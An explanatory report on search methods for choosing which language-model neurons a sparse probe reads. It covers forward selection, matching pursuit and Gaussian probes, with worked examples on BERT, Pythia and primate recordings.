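# Greedy forward selection and iterative pruning of the neurons a probe reads

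## What a sparse probe is and why choosing its neurons is a search problem

A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a neural network's input from the activity of a few of the network's neurons. Researchers use sparse probes to find out where a language model encodes information such as the language of a text or the tense of a verb, and how many neurons are needed to recover it. Fitting the classifier is easy once its neurons are chosen, but choosing them is hard because one layer can hold thousands of neurons, and even sets of ten are too numerous to try them all. Statisticians faced the same problem, which they call variable selection or feature subset selection, long before language models existed, and they developed most of the search methods now used on neurons.

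### Neurons, layers and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then computes a new list from the previous layer's output. The list a layer produces for a token is called an activation vector. Each position in that vector is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation. Pythia is a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. Its smallest model has 6 layers of 2,048 neurons each, and its 6.9-billion-parameter model has 32 layers of 16,384.

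Papers define "neuron" differently. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use the word only for the immediate output of a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately (for instance, one that pushes negative values towards zero). Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, use it for any coordinate of a word's representation, mainly the 768 coordinates of the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model. This report uses the wider definition, since the search problem is the same under both.

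Take the feature "this text is French". Gurnee and colleagues ran about 28,000 passages from the European Parliament's proceedings, in nine languages, through the Pythia models and averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of a passage. Each passage then has one vector $a = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$ and one label $y$, equal to 1 if the passage is French and 0 if it is not. A logistic probe converts the vector into a probability:

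$$p(y = 1 \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(w_1 a_1 + \dots + w_d a_d + b)\right)}$$

Training picks the coefficients $w_1, \dots, w_d$ and the constant $b$ that maximize the probability of the known labels. A large positive $w_j$ means a high activation of neuron $j$ counts as evidence for French.

A dense probe reads all $d$ neurons. A $k$-sparse probe has at most $k$ nonzero coefficients, so it reads at most $k$ neurons, and at $k = 1$ it amounts to a threshold on a single neuron. Besides locating the feature, a small $k$ partly addresses a common concern about probing, that a classifier with thousands of coefficients may learn the task on its own from incidental correlations in the data. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a probe with very little capacity is less able to do this.

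### The subset problem

Write $D = \{1, \dots, d\}$ for the neurons of the layer, $C$ for a candidate set, and $a_C$ for the part of the activation vector that belongs to $C$. For each $C$ there is a separate probe with its own fitted parameters $\theta_C$. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues state the aim as finding

$$C^{\star} = \underset{C \subseteq D,\ |C| \le k}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta_C}\left(y^{(n)} \mid a_C^{(n)}\right)$$

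where the sum runs over held-out data, that is, labelled examples that played no part in fitting $\theta_C$. The quantity inside is the log-likelihood. It is high when the probe puts high probability on the correct labels, and it drops steeply when the probe is confidently wrong.

Trying every possible set of neurons becomes impractical as $k$ grows. A toy layer of 10 neurons has only 120 sets of three. A layer with $d = 768$ has 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples. A computer that fitted and scored a thousand probes a second would finish the triples in 21 hours. There are about $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ sets of ten, which would take the same computer close to 600 billion years. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wanted $k$ to go up to at least 50, where there are around $10^{79}$ sets.

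Probably no algorithm can find the best subset quickly in every case, even by skipping most of the candidates, because the problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved it in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size would also give fast solutions to a very large class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. Natarajan proved this for linear regression in 1995. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) proves a stronger result. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm succeeds on every input, even if $k$ variables are guaranteed to fit the target exactly and the algorithm may choose many more than $k$ variables and leave some error. *Strong NP-Hardness for Sparse Optimization with Concave Penalty Functions* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2015) also covers logistic regression, in the version where each nonzero coefficient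 adds a fixed penalty, and shows that even getting within a certain distance of the optimum is hard.

These theorems concern the worst case. The proof by Foster and colleagues builds a data matrix that encodes a logic puzzle, and a language model's activations presumably look quite different. The theorems rule out a method that is both fast and optimal on every dataset, but a fast method may still do well on the data people actually have. Foster and colleagues point to a guarantee for forward selection, which adds one variable at a time. The guarantee holds roughly when no variable is close to being a combination of the others, so it doesn't apply when some neurons are near-copies of each other.

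### Why a few neurons might carry a feature

This would matter little if features didn't tend to line up with neurons. The argument that they do is based on the nonlinearity. The residual stream, the running total that a transformer passes from layer to layer, has no special axes. Ignoring normalization, the components that read it begin by multiplying it by a matrix, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and have the same model. A nonlinearity, however, acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating its input would change the result. Interpretability researchers call the axes it acts on a privileged basis, which gives training some reason to align features with single neurons.

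Experiments also support this argument. Gurnee and colleagues probed early layers of a Pythia model for two-word phrases and found that the 50 best neurons predicted better than the 50 best coordinates obtained by multiplying the activations by a random matrix. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used activations taken right after the nonlinearity than when they used the outputs of the same layers, one matrix multiplication later. By the same reasoning, there is less reason to treat the 768 final-layer coordinates of BERT as natural units, though a probe can still search them.

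Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that activate on French text and little else, apart from things like French names in non-French sentences. Setting one such neuron to zero in the smallest Pythia model raised the model's prediction loss on French passages by 8 percent on average and barely changed its loss on other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the corresponding rise was only 0.2 percent, plausibly because the larger model has other neurons that serve much the same function.

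Other features have no neuron to themselves. A model has to represent far more features than it has neurons, and it can do this by superposition, in which each neuron responds to many unrelated things and only a combination of neurons identifies any one of them. For the phrase "social security", Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that each also fire on plenty of other text. The sum of the three separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed. A feature may also be a composite. "Athlete" could be the union of separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on, and "living female footballer" could be the conjunction of three neurons that each stand for something simpler. In both cases a 1-sparse probe does poorly and a 3-sparse probe may do well, so the scores alone do not show whether a feature is in superposition or is a composite.

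Redundant neurons cause a different problem. If two neurons carry the same information about French, a 1-sparse probe can use either, and a larger probe gains nothing from reading both. Kohavi and John (1997) point out in *Wrappers for feature subset selection* that the best subset need not be unique, since one of two perfectly correlated inputs can always replace the other. So even if a search returns only one French neuron, there may be others.

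A good score also does not establish that the chosen neuron is specific to the feature. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with transcoders, which are separately trained substitutes for a layer that break its computation into a larger number of rarely active features. On 113 probing tasks, the neurons did as well as or better than all eight transcoders tested. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the neurons still reached a mean score of 0.988, where 1 means that every example with the phrase outranks every example without it. But the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained the target phrase in close to 0 percent of cases, against 75.6 percent for transcoder features.

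### Filters, wrappers and coefficient rankings

A filter scores each neuron separately and keeps the top $k$. The simplest score is the difference between the neuron's average activation on French passages and its average on the rest. This takes $d$ small calculations and a sort, and then only one probe has to be trained. However, a filter doesn't account for how neurons combine.

Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give examples of this that carry over directly to neurons. Suppose two neurons each average $+1$ on French passages and $-1$ on others, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If their fluctuations are independent, averaging the two neurons keeps the same class means but reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the pair separates the classes better than either neuron does. If their fluctuations are identical,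 the second neuron adds nothing. If the fluctuations run in opposite directions, they cancel, and the pair separates the classes almost perfectly. The individual scores are the same in all three cases. Guyon and Elisseeff also show that a variable a filter would discard, because it has no predictive value alone, can help when it shares its noise with a useful variable, since the classifier can then subtract the noise out.

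Wrappers deal with this by scoring whole sets. Kohavi and John describe a wrapper as treating the learning algorithm as a black box. It trains the classifier on a candidate set, tests its predictions on held-out examples, and uses the result to choose the next set. Because there are too many sets to try them all, most wrappers are greedy. Forward selection starts with no neurons and repeatedly adds the one that improves the probe most. The plain version trains a probe for every candidate at every step. Backward elimination starts with the full layer and repeatedly removes the neuron whose removal harms the probe least. Neither method reverses an earlier choice, so the final set can depend on the order in which neurons were added or removed, which is called path dependence.

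The remaining family of methods trains a dense probe, ranks the neurons by the size of their coefficients, $|w_j|$, and keeps the top ones. Unlike a filter, this takes the other neurons into account, because training fits all the coefficients together, and it takes far less compute than a wrapper. However, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that it is less robust than selecting by performance, because coefficients depend on the correlation between neurons, their variance and the penalty used in training. For example, doubling the scale of a neuron halves the coefficient it needs. And if two neurons are exact copies, a penalty on squared coefficients is smallest when they split a weight $w$ equally, since $2(w/2)^2$ is half of $w^2$. Each copy then looks half as important as it would alone, and both may rank below a less useful neuron.

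Pruning with retraining is intermediate between coefficient rankings and wrappers. It removes the neurons with the smallest coefficients, fits a new probe to the rest, and repeats until $k$ are left, as in the adaptive thresholding of Gurnee and colleagues. The sequence of set sizes is called the schedule. If pruning removes one of two duplicate neurons, the refit can move the full weight to the other, which a single ranking never does. Unlike a wrapper, however, pruning does not test how the probe would have performed if a different set of neurons had been kept.

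### Measuring a probe, and on which data

Accuracy is a poor guide for rare features. About 11 percent of the passages in the French task are positive, so a probe that always answers "not French" is right 89 percent of the time. Gurnee and colleagues mainly use the F1 score instead. Precision is the share of passages marked French that really are French, recall is the share of French passages that the probe finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

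$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If 110 of 1,000 passages are French and the probe marks 120 passages as French, 99 of them correctly, its precision is 0.825, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.86. A probe that never answers "French" has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several things, while the reverse pattern suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns.

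Torroba Hennigen and colleagues prefer normalized mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the label that the chosen neurons remove. Uncertainty here is entropy, $H(Y)$, in bits. The probe supplies an estimate of what remains once the activations are known, namely its average surprise at the correct labels, so that

$$\text{NMI} \approx \frac{H(Y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log_2 p_{\theta_C}\left(y^{(n)} \mid a_C^{(n)}\right)}{H(Y)}$$

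With 11 percent positives, $H(Y)$ is about 0.5 bits. A probe whose average surprise is 0.1 bits therefore has a normalized mutual information of 0.8, and one that always gives a positive label a probability of 11 percent scores 0. In expectation the estimate is a lower bound, since a better probe might extract more information from the same neurons. It is also the log-likelihood from the subset problem on a different scale, so on the same data the same set of neurons maximizes both. Normalized mutual information can differ sharply from accuracy. On Latin, the probes of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues averaged just over 65 percent accuracy across grammatical attributes, the same as always guessing the most common value, and their normalized mutual information was roughly zero.

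Whatever the measure, a wrapper needs three separate datasets. It fits each probe's coefficients on training data and compares candidate sets on selection data, also called validation data. The reported score comes from test data, which the search never uses. Separate test data are necessary because a search over many candidates will find some that do well by luck. For example, suppose 768 neurons have no relation to the label, and half of the 100 selection examples are French. Each 1-sparse probe would be right on about 50 examples, give or take 5. The best of the 768 would probably be right on about 65, but its accuracy on fresh data would fall back to 50%. A filter or a pruning method can choose its neurons from the training data alone, but it still needs selection data if the experimenter tries several penalties or values of $k$ and keeps the best.

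## Forward selection with a probe retrained for every candidate

Suppose a researcher wants to find the 50 of the 768 neurons in BERT's last layer that best predict whether an English verb is in the past or present tense. Plain forward selection can do this with any kind of probe, and the computation it needs is easy to work out in advance.

### The procedure

Write $L(C)$ for the log-likelihood, on selection data, of a probe trained on the neurons in $C$.

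1. Start with the empty set, $C_0 = \varnothing$.
2. For every neuron $j$ outside the current set $C_i$, train a probe on $C_i \cup \{j\}$ and compute $L(C_i \cup \{j\})$.
3. Add the neuron with the highest value:
$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \{j^{\star}\}, \qquad j^{\star} = \underset{j \notin C_i}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; L(C_i \cup \{j\})$$
4. Return to step 2 unless a stopping rule applies.
5. Score the final probe on test data.

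The first round trains 768 probes that read one neuron each. These are all the sets of size one, so the winner is the best single neuron by this measure. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses this round alone as a baseline, fitting one logistic probe per neuron for each concept and keeping the neuron with the highest log-likelihood. The second round tries only the 767 pairs that contain the winner, out of nearly 300,000 possible pairs, and each later round, up to the 50th, tries an even smaller share of the sets of its size. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that a greedy search therefore becomes more likely to miss the best set as the sets grow.

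The simplest stopping rule is a budget, here $k = 50$. Another is to stop when the gain from one more input is too small. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses both rules in the reverse search, which selects human-readable concepts to predict a neuron's activation. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if the next one improves the fit by less than a set tolerance. *Gesture Decoding Using ECoG Signals from Human Sensorimotor Cortex*, which selects electrodes on the surface of the brain, treats accuracy as saturated when one more electrode does not significantly increase it.

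A stopping rule based on gains works better on selection data than on training data. Without a penalty, an extra neuron can never lower the best log-likelihood a probe reaches on its own training data, so a search that stopped only when those gains vanished might run through most of the layer. Even on selection data, the rule can end the search too early if the next two neurons help only as a pair. It is safer to run the search to the full budget and then keep the size that scored best on selection data.

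The selected sets are nested, $C_1 \subset C_2 \subset \dots \subset C_{50}$, so one run to 50 neurons also gives a set for every smaller $k$ without extra training. If the search continues until no neurons are left, the order of addition ranks the whole layer, which is how *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) interprets it. The best sets of each size need not be nested, since the best pair may leave out the best single neuron. A low rank also doesn't mean that a neuron carries little information about tense, since a near-copy of the first neuron may be added close to last.

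### From regression to wrappers

Forward selection comes from linear regression. *On best subset regression* (2011) describes the textbook version, which first picks the variable that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors, then the one that leaves the smallest sum together with the first, and so on. Stepwise regression, which M. A. Efroymson described in 1960, adds a check after each addition and drops any variable that the new one has made redundant. Forward selection also has several names in signal processing. Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues list orthogonal least squares, order recursive matching pursuit and optimized orthogonal matching pursuit in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* (2011), and say that all of them are what statisticians call forward selection.

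The regression version uses squared error, usually measured on the same data used to fit the model. The wrappers Kohavi and John described in 1997 keep the loop but use the held-out performance of any classifier instead. Probing needs this more general form because a probe may be a logistic regression or a small neural network.

### Counting the probes

In round $i$ the set already holds $i - 1$ neurons, so there are $d - i + 1$ candidates. Choosing $k$ neurons therefore takes

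$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (d - i + 1) = kd - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

fits. With $d = 768$ and $k = 50$, this is $38{,}400 - 1{,}225 = 37{,}175$.

Published counts differ from this figure. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues give 38,400 as an order of magnitude, which is $kd$ without the correction. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give 37,893 for the same example, a harmless error that comes from counting an extra round of 718 probes for a 51st neuron. Antverg and Belinkov make a larger error when they write that ranking the whole layer greedily with a linear probe would require retraining the probe $d!$ times. For $d = 768$, that number has 1,885 digits. It is the number of possible orderings of the neurons, but the greedy procedure builds only one ordering, which takes $d(d+1)/2 = 295{,}296$ fits. That is still a lot of training, but a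 cluster could do it if the probe were small.

| Fits needed | 10 neurons | 50 neurons | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer (768 neurons) | 7,635 | 37,175 | 295,296 |
| Smallest Pythia, one layer (2,048) | 20,435 | 101,175 | 2,098,176 |
| Pythia 6.9B, one layer (16,384) | 163,795 | 817,975 | 134,225,920 |

Whether 37,175 fits are too many depends on how long the probe takes to train. At one second each, they take a little over ten hours for one property in one layer. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains the probe ten times for every candidate on different parts of the data, would raise this to more than four days. Stańczak and colleagues used a probe retrained for every set of neurons as a benchmark. It took hours, while their other probes took minutes or less, and they ran it on only six of their 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute.

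The search is less demanding than the number of probes suggests. Most of the probes are small, since the average candidate set on the way to 50 neurons has about 25 members. The candidates within a round are also independent, so 768 processors could finish the search in the time of 50 successive fits. The rounds have to run in order because each one starts from the set selected in the previous round.

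### A test on recorded brain cells

Full forward selection takes much less computation with a hundred candidates than with thousands, and neuroscientists often use it on cells they have recorded. For example, *Rat anterior cingulate cortex recalls features of remote reward locations* selects the 20 cells that best reveal a rat's position. Researchers have also used it on artificial networks. In *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2*, Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2020) chose 103 units from the second layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, to match recordings from a monkey's visual cortex rather than to predict a label.

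Backen, Treue and Martinez-Trujillo (2018) compared forward selection with a filter in *Encoding of Spatial Attention by Primate Prefrontal Cortex Neuronal Ensembles*, which comes closer to sparse probing. They implanted a 96-electrode grid in the prefrontal cortex of each of two macaques. On every trial, the monkey saw two patches of moving dots, one on each side, and a colour cue indicated which patch to attend to. A linear classifier used half a second of activity after the cue to predict which side the monkey was attending to and, as a separate task, whether the dots were moving up or down. Each of the nine recording sessions yielded 61 to 136 usable units, where a unit is a single cell or a few cells whose signals the electrode could not separate.

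The filter ranked units by how well each one alone predicted the label. Forward selection started with the same top unit, but its peak accuracy was higher in all nine sessions on both tasks, by 0.3 to 6.7 percentage points and by 2.8 on average. It also tended to peak with fewer units. For direction of motion, it peaked at a median of 41 units, compared with 79 for the filter. In one session, 18 units chosen by forward selection reached 75.3 percent accuracy, while the filter peaked at 73.7 percent with 98 units.

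Part of this advantage is probably luck. Backen and colleagues used the same cross-validated accuracy to choose the units and to report the result, with no separate test data, and forward selection compares far more candidate sets than the filter does. A full run on 136 units scores 9,316 sets. They also repeated the entire search on shuffled labels, so that the chance level included the benefit of searching. In one monkey, forward selection decoded the attended side with 58 to 63 percent accuracy, which was not significantly better than its accuracy on shuffled labels. For direction of motion, accuracy was significantly better than on shuffled labels at nearly all set sizes in both monkeys.

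The experiment also suggests where the real part of the gain comes from. Forward selection sometimes added units that predicted little alone before units that predicted well. To test whether shared noise mattered, Backen and colleagues shuffled the trials within each condition separately for each unit. This preserves each unit's relation to the label but removes the correlation between units' noise on a given trial. For direction of motion, accuracy fell for most of the forward-selected sets and hardly changed for the filter's sets. One would expect this if some of the selected units cancelled noise in others, as in the examples from Guyon and Elisseeff, though the search may also have picked up patterns peculiar to those trials.

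### Orthogonal matching pursuit

The main way to reduce computation is to train a new probe only for the candidate that is selected. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing method from 1993, adds the neuron whose activations correlate most strongly with the current probe's errors. *Group Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Logistic Regression* (Lozano, Swirszcz and Abe, 2011) takes a version of the method that selects groups of variables and extends it from linear to logistic regression. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Text Classification* (Skianis, Tziortziotis and Vazirgiannis, 2018) describes the logistic algorithm for single variables, which in that paper are words.

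For the tense probe, let $y^{(n)}$ be 1 if verb $n$ is in the past tense and 0 otherwise, and let $p^{(n)}$ be the probability of past tense under the current probe. Each round computes the errors and then a score for every unused neuron:

$$r^{(n)} = y^{(n)} - p^{(n)}, \qquad s_j = \left|\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_j^{(n)}\, r^{(n)}\right|$$

If the probe gives a verb a 10 percent chance of being past tense, the error is 0.9 if the verb is past tense and −0.1 if it is present tense. The score $s_j$ is large if neuron $j$ is consistently high where the errors are positive and low where they are negative, or the other way round. The algorithm adds the neuron with the largest score, refits all the coefficients on the enlarged set, and computes new errors. It stops at $k$ neurons or when the largest score falls below a threshold.

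The score is also the slope of the training log-likelihood as the coefficient $w_j$ moves away from zero with the other coefficients held fixed. Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, use this slope to define matching pursuit for likelihoods besides the logistic one. If the search begins with a probe that has only the constant $b$, then $p^{(n)}$ is the share of past-tense verbs, and $s_j$ is proportional to the difference between the neuron's average activation on past-tense and on present-tense verbs. The first neuron chosen is therefore the one a mean-difference filter would choose. From the second round on, the errors come from a probe that includes the chosen neurons, so a copy of the first neuron scores close to zero.

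Selecting 50 neurons now takes 50 fits instead of 37,175. Computing the scores still requires a pass through the activations in every round, but each pass is a single matrix multiplication.

The saving can change which neuron the algorithm adds. In linear regression it is possible to say exactly when. Treat the activations of neuron $j$ across all the examples as one long vector, and subtract the part that a linear combination of the chosen neurons can reproduce. Call the remainder $\tilde{a}_j$. As Soussen and colleagues show, the two methods choose by

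$$\text{matching pursuit: } \max_j\, |\langle r, \tilde{a}_j \rangle| \qquad\qquad \text{full search: } \max_j\, \frac{|\langle r, \tilde{a}_j \rangle|}{\lVert \tilde{a}_j \rVert}$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is a vector's length. Matching pursuit thus marks a neuron down for resembling those already in the set. The full search does not, because refitting can give a small remainder a large coefficient.

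In this example, the error vector and the activations of two candidate neurons, A and B, are scaled to length 1. Neuron A is unrelated to the chosen neurons, so its remainder has length 1, and its correlation with the errors is 0.3. The chosen neurons already account for 91 percent of neuron B's squared length, which leaves a remainder of length 0.3 whose correlation with the errors is 0.8. Matching pursuit scores A at 0.3 and B at $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$, so it adds A. The full search adds B because the squared error falls by the square of the correlation, which is 64 percent with B and 9 percent with A.

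A neuron that mainly cancels another neuron's noise may well look like B, since the two have to share that noise. The monkey recordings suggest that such neurons give the full search part of its advantage over a filter. If so, matching pursuit may lose some of that advantage. On the other hand, a probe that relies on a small remainder needs large coefficients, which may not generalize to new data.

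If the neurons are uncorrelated, the two methods make the same choices. *Sampling Requirements and Accelerated Schemes for Sparse Linear Regression with Orthogonal Least-Squares* (2016) notes this for exactly orthogonal inputs, and Soussen and colleagues add that the methods differ little when inputs are nearly orthogonal. They can differ greatly when inputs are correlated. Soussen and colleagues prove that some collections of inputs contain subsets that matching pursuit never recovers, whatever combination of the subset makes up the target, and that the full search does not have this problem. In their simulations, though, neither method was consistently better.

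The two methods can also disagree because of scale. Doubling a neuron's activations doubles its matching-pursuit score but doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalized probe trained on that neuron. Researchers should therefore put all neurons on a common scale first. Even then, the methods can disagree with a logistic probe in ways they don't with linear regression, because $s_j$ measures only the initial slope of the log-likelihood. A neuron with a steeper slope may give a smaller total gain than one with a gentler slope, so the methods can differ as early as the first round.

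### Warm starts and shortlists

Other methods still train candidate probes, but train each one faster or train fewer of them. A warm start begins each candidate's training from the current probe's coefficients, with the new coefficient set to zero. A logistic probe with a fixed penalty on squared coefficients has only one optimum, so a warm start reaches the same probe sooner. With a neural-network probe, a warm start may produce a different probe.

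Singh, Kubica and colleagues (2009), in *Parallel Large Scale Feature Selection for Logistic Regression*, go further with what they call single feature optimization. According to the related patent, *Feature selection for large scale models* (2012), the method holds the existing model fixed while it tries each new feature. Each trial then fits one coefficient instead of up to 50. The drawback is similar to that of matching pursuit. In linear regression with all inputs on the same scale, the two methods rank candidates in the same order, so this one would also rank neuron A above neuron B.

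Prefiltering reduces the number of candidates. Gurnee and colleagues suggest a two-stage design, in which a very fast heuristic finds the relevant neurons and layers and a slower method then improves the selection. Cutting the BERT layer to the 100 neurons with the largest mean differences would reduce the number of fits needed to choose 50 from 37,175 to 3,775. But the filter would probably discard a neuron whose only use is to cancel noise, and the later search could not select it.

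Redrawing the shortlist every round reduces this risk if the scores take the current set into account. For example, a full probe could be trained for each of the ten neurons with the highest matching-pursuit scores, for a total of 500 fits. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* also tries ten candidates per round, but it chooses them using the coefficients of an earlier model that used many concepts at once. It runs at most ten rounds, so it needs at most 100 fits per neuron, each taking a fraction of a second.

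## Greedy selection with a probe that is fitted once

Matching pursuit and shortlists reduce the number of probes that a greedy search has to train. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues train only one. They fit it to the whole layer, then derive from it a probe for any smaller set of neurons. They call a probe that allows this decomposable. The search still compares 37,175 candidate sets to select 50 of BERT's 768 neurons, but it does so without training any more probes.

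A logistic probe isn't decomposable, because the right coefficient for one neuron depends on which other neurons the probe reads. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this problem by modelling the activations rather than the boundary between the labels.

### One Gaussian for each label

Take the tense of English verbs again, with the two labels past and present. The probe assumes that the activation vectors of words with label $v$ follow a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve:

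$$p(a \mid v) = \mathcal{N}(a;\ \mu_v, \Sigma_v)$$

Fitting the probe requires only averages over the training words. The vector $\mu_v$ holds each neuron's mean activation on words with label $v$. The matrix $\Sigma_v$ holds each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons elsewhere. The probe also stores $\pi_v$, the share of words with label $v$. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues add a Bayesian prior, which keeps $\Sigma_v$ invertible when a label has fewer training words than the layer has neurons.

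To get the probe for a set $C$, one keeps the entries of $\mu_v$ that belong to $C$, keeps the matching rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$, and drops the rest. This works because any subset of the coordinates of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, with exactly those parameters. Bayes' rule then turns the densities into a prediction:

$$p(v \mid a_C) = \frac{\pi_v\, \mathcal{N}(a_C;\ \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} \pi_{v'}\, \mathcal{N}(a_C;\ \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}$$

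Without the prior, the result is identical to a Gaussian probe fitted from scratch on the neurons in $C$.

Statisticians call this classifier quadratic discriminant analysis. Each label has its own covariance matrix, so the boundary between two labels can be a curve such as an ellipse or a parabola, whereas a linear probe's boundary is always a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Suppose a neuron averages zero on both tenses but varies much more on past-tense verbs. A linear probe cannot use that neuron alone to distinguish the tenses, but the Gaussian probe can. The choice of probe therefore affects which neurons the search finds.

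### One greedy step

Consider a toy layer of three neurons in which the two tenses are equally common and, for simplicity, have the same covariance matrix:

$$\mu_{\text{past}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mu_{\text{present}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.8 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.72 \\ 0.8 & 0.72 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neuron 2 is close to a copy of neuron 1. Neuron 3 has the same mean on both tenses, so it predicts nothing alone, but it shares much of neuron 1's noise. Suppose the search has already selected neuron 1. To test neuron 3 as the second choice, it drops everything that belongs to neuron 2:

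$$\mu_{\text{past}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mu_{\text{present}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Next it scores the validation words. Suppose one is a past-tense verb with activations of −0.2, −0.1 and −1 on neurons 1, 2 and 3. With neuron 1 alone, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.40. Adding neuron 2 raises this to 0.42, and adding neuron 3 raises it to 0.97. Neuron 3 averages zero on both tenses, so its low activation is evidence that noise also pulled neuron 1 down on this word.

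The search repeats this for every validation word and selects the candidate with the highest log-likelihood. If the words followed these Gaussians, neuron 1 alone would classify 84.1 percent of them correctly, neurons 1 and 2 together 84.8 percent, and neurons 1 and 3 together 95.2 percent. The search would add neuron 3, which a filter based on mean differences would rank last. In the actual English data, the second round compares 767 candidates on 2,059 validation words.

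A logistic probe needs retraining when its set of neurons changes. In this example, the Gaussian probe for neurons 1 and 3 makes the same predictions as a logistic probe with coefficients of about 5.6 and −4.4. The probe for neuron 1 alone has a coefficient of 2, so deleting neuron 3 from the logistic probe without retraining would leave neuron 1's coefficient at 5.6 and make the predictions far too confident. The Gaussian probe stores the covariances, so the right coefficients for either set can be computed from them.

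### What the search still has to compute

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues describe the time needed to obtain a probe for a subset as constant. That is fair for the parameters, which a program only has to look up. Evaluating the density is another matter, since its logarithm is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_C - \mu_{v,C})^{\top}\, \Sigma_{v,C}^{-1}\, (a_C - \mu_{v,C}) + \log\det \Sigma_{v,C} + |C| \log 2\pi\right]$$

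For each candidate set and label, the program must invert a matrix or do equivalent work, which takes on the order of $|C|^3$ operations. It then needs about $|C|^2$ multiplications per validation word, which is 4 for a pair of neurons and 2,500 for a set of 50. A program can avoid much of this by reusing its calculations for the current set, because each candidate adds only one row and one column to the matrix. Even so, Antverg and Belinkov say the greedy search takes a lot of computation compared with their own ranking by mean differences.

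This method still takes much less computation than retraining. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ran all their experiments, on two kinds of word representation in 36 languages, in 2 days and 19 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. At one second per fit, a search that retrained its probe for every candidate would have finished about six attributes of BERT in that time. NeuroX, a public toolkit for ranking neurons, implements the method.

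The idea is older than its use in probing. Fauvel, Dechesne and colleagues (2015), in *Fast forward feature selection for the nonlinear classification of hyperspectral images*, used it to choose wavelengths for classifying land cover. A hyperspectral image records the brightness of each pixel in a hundred or more narrow bands of the spectrum. They fitted one Gaussian per type of land cover on all the bands, then selected bands greedily, getting each smaller model by dropping rows and columns from the covariance matrices. They also avoided refitting during cross-validation by subtracting the contribution of each held-out fifth of the pixels from the stored means and covariances.

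On a 103-band image of Pavia, Italy, the Gaussian search with five-fold cross-validation took between 29 and 43 seconds on a laptop, and it took hardly longer with 400 training pixels per class than with 50. Tuning and training a support vector machine, a standard nonlinear classifier, on all the bands took 11 seconds with 50 pixels per class and 505 seconds with 400. Averages take little time to compute, so the run time of the Gaussian search depends mostly on how many bands it selects.

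### BERT and fastText in 36 languages

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used this speed to run a large survey. They took about 420,000 sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences with grammatical annotations. They probed for attributes such as tense, number, gender and case, excluding any value with fewer than 100 distinct words in the training, validation or test data. They tested the last layer of multilingual BERT and the vectors of fastText, an older system that gives each word the same 300-number vector in every sentence. For each attribute in each language, they fitted the Gaussians on training data, selected 50 neurons by log-likelihood on validation data and scored the result on test data.

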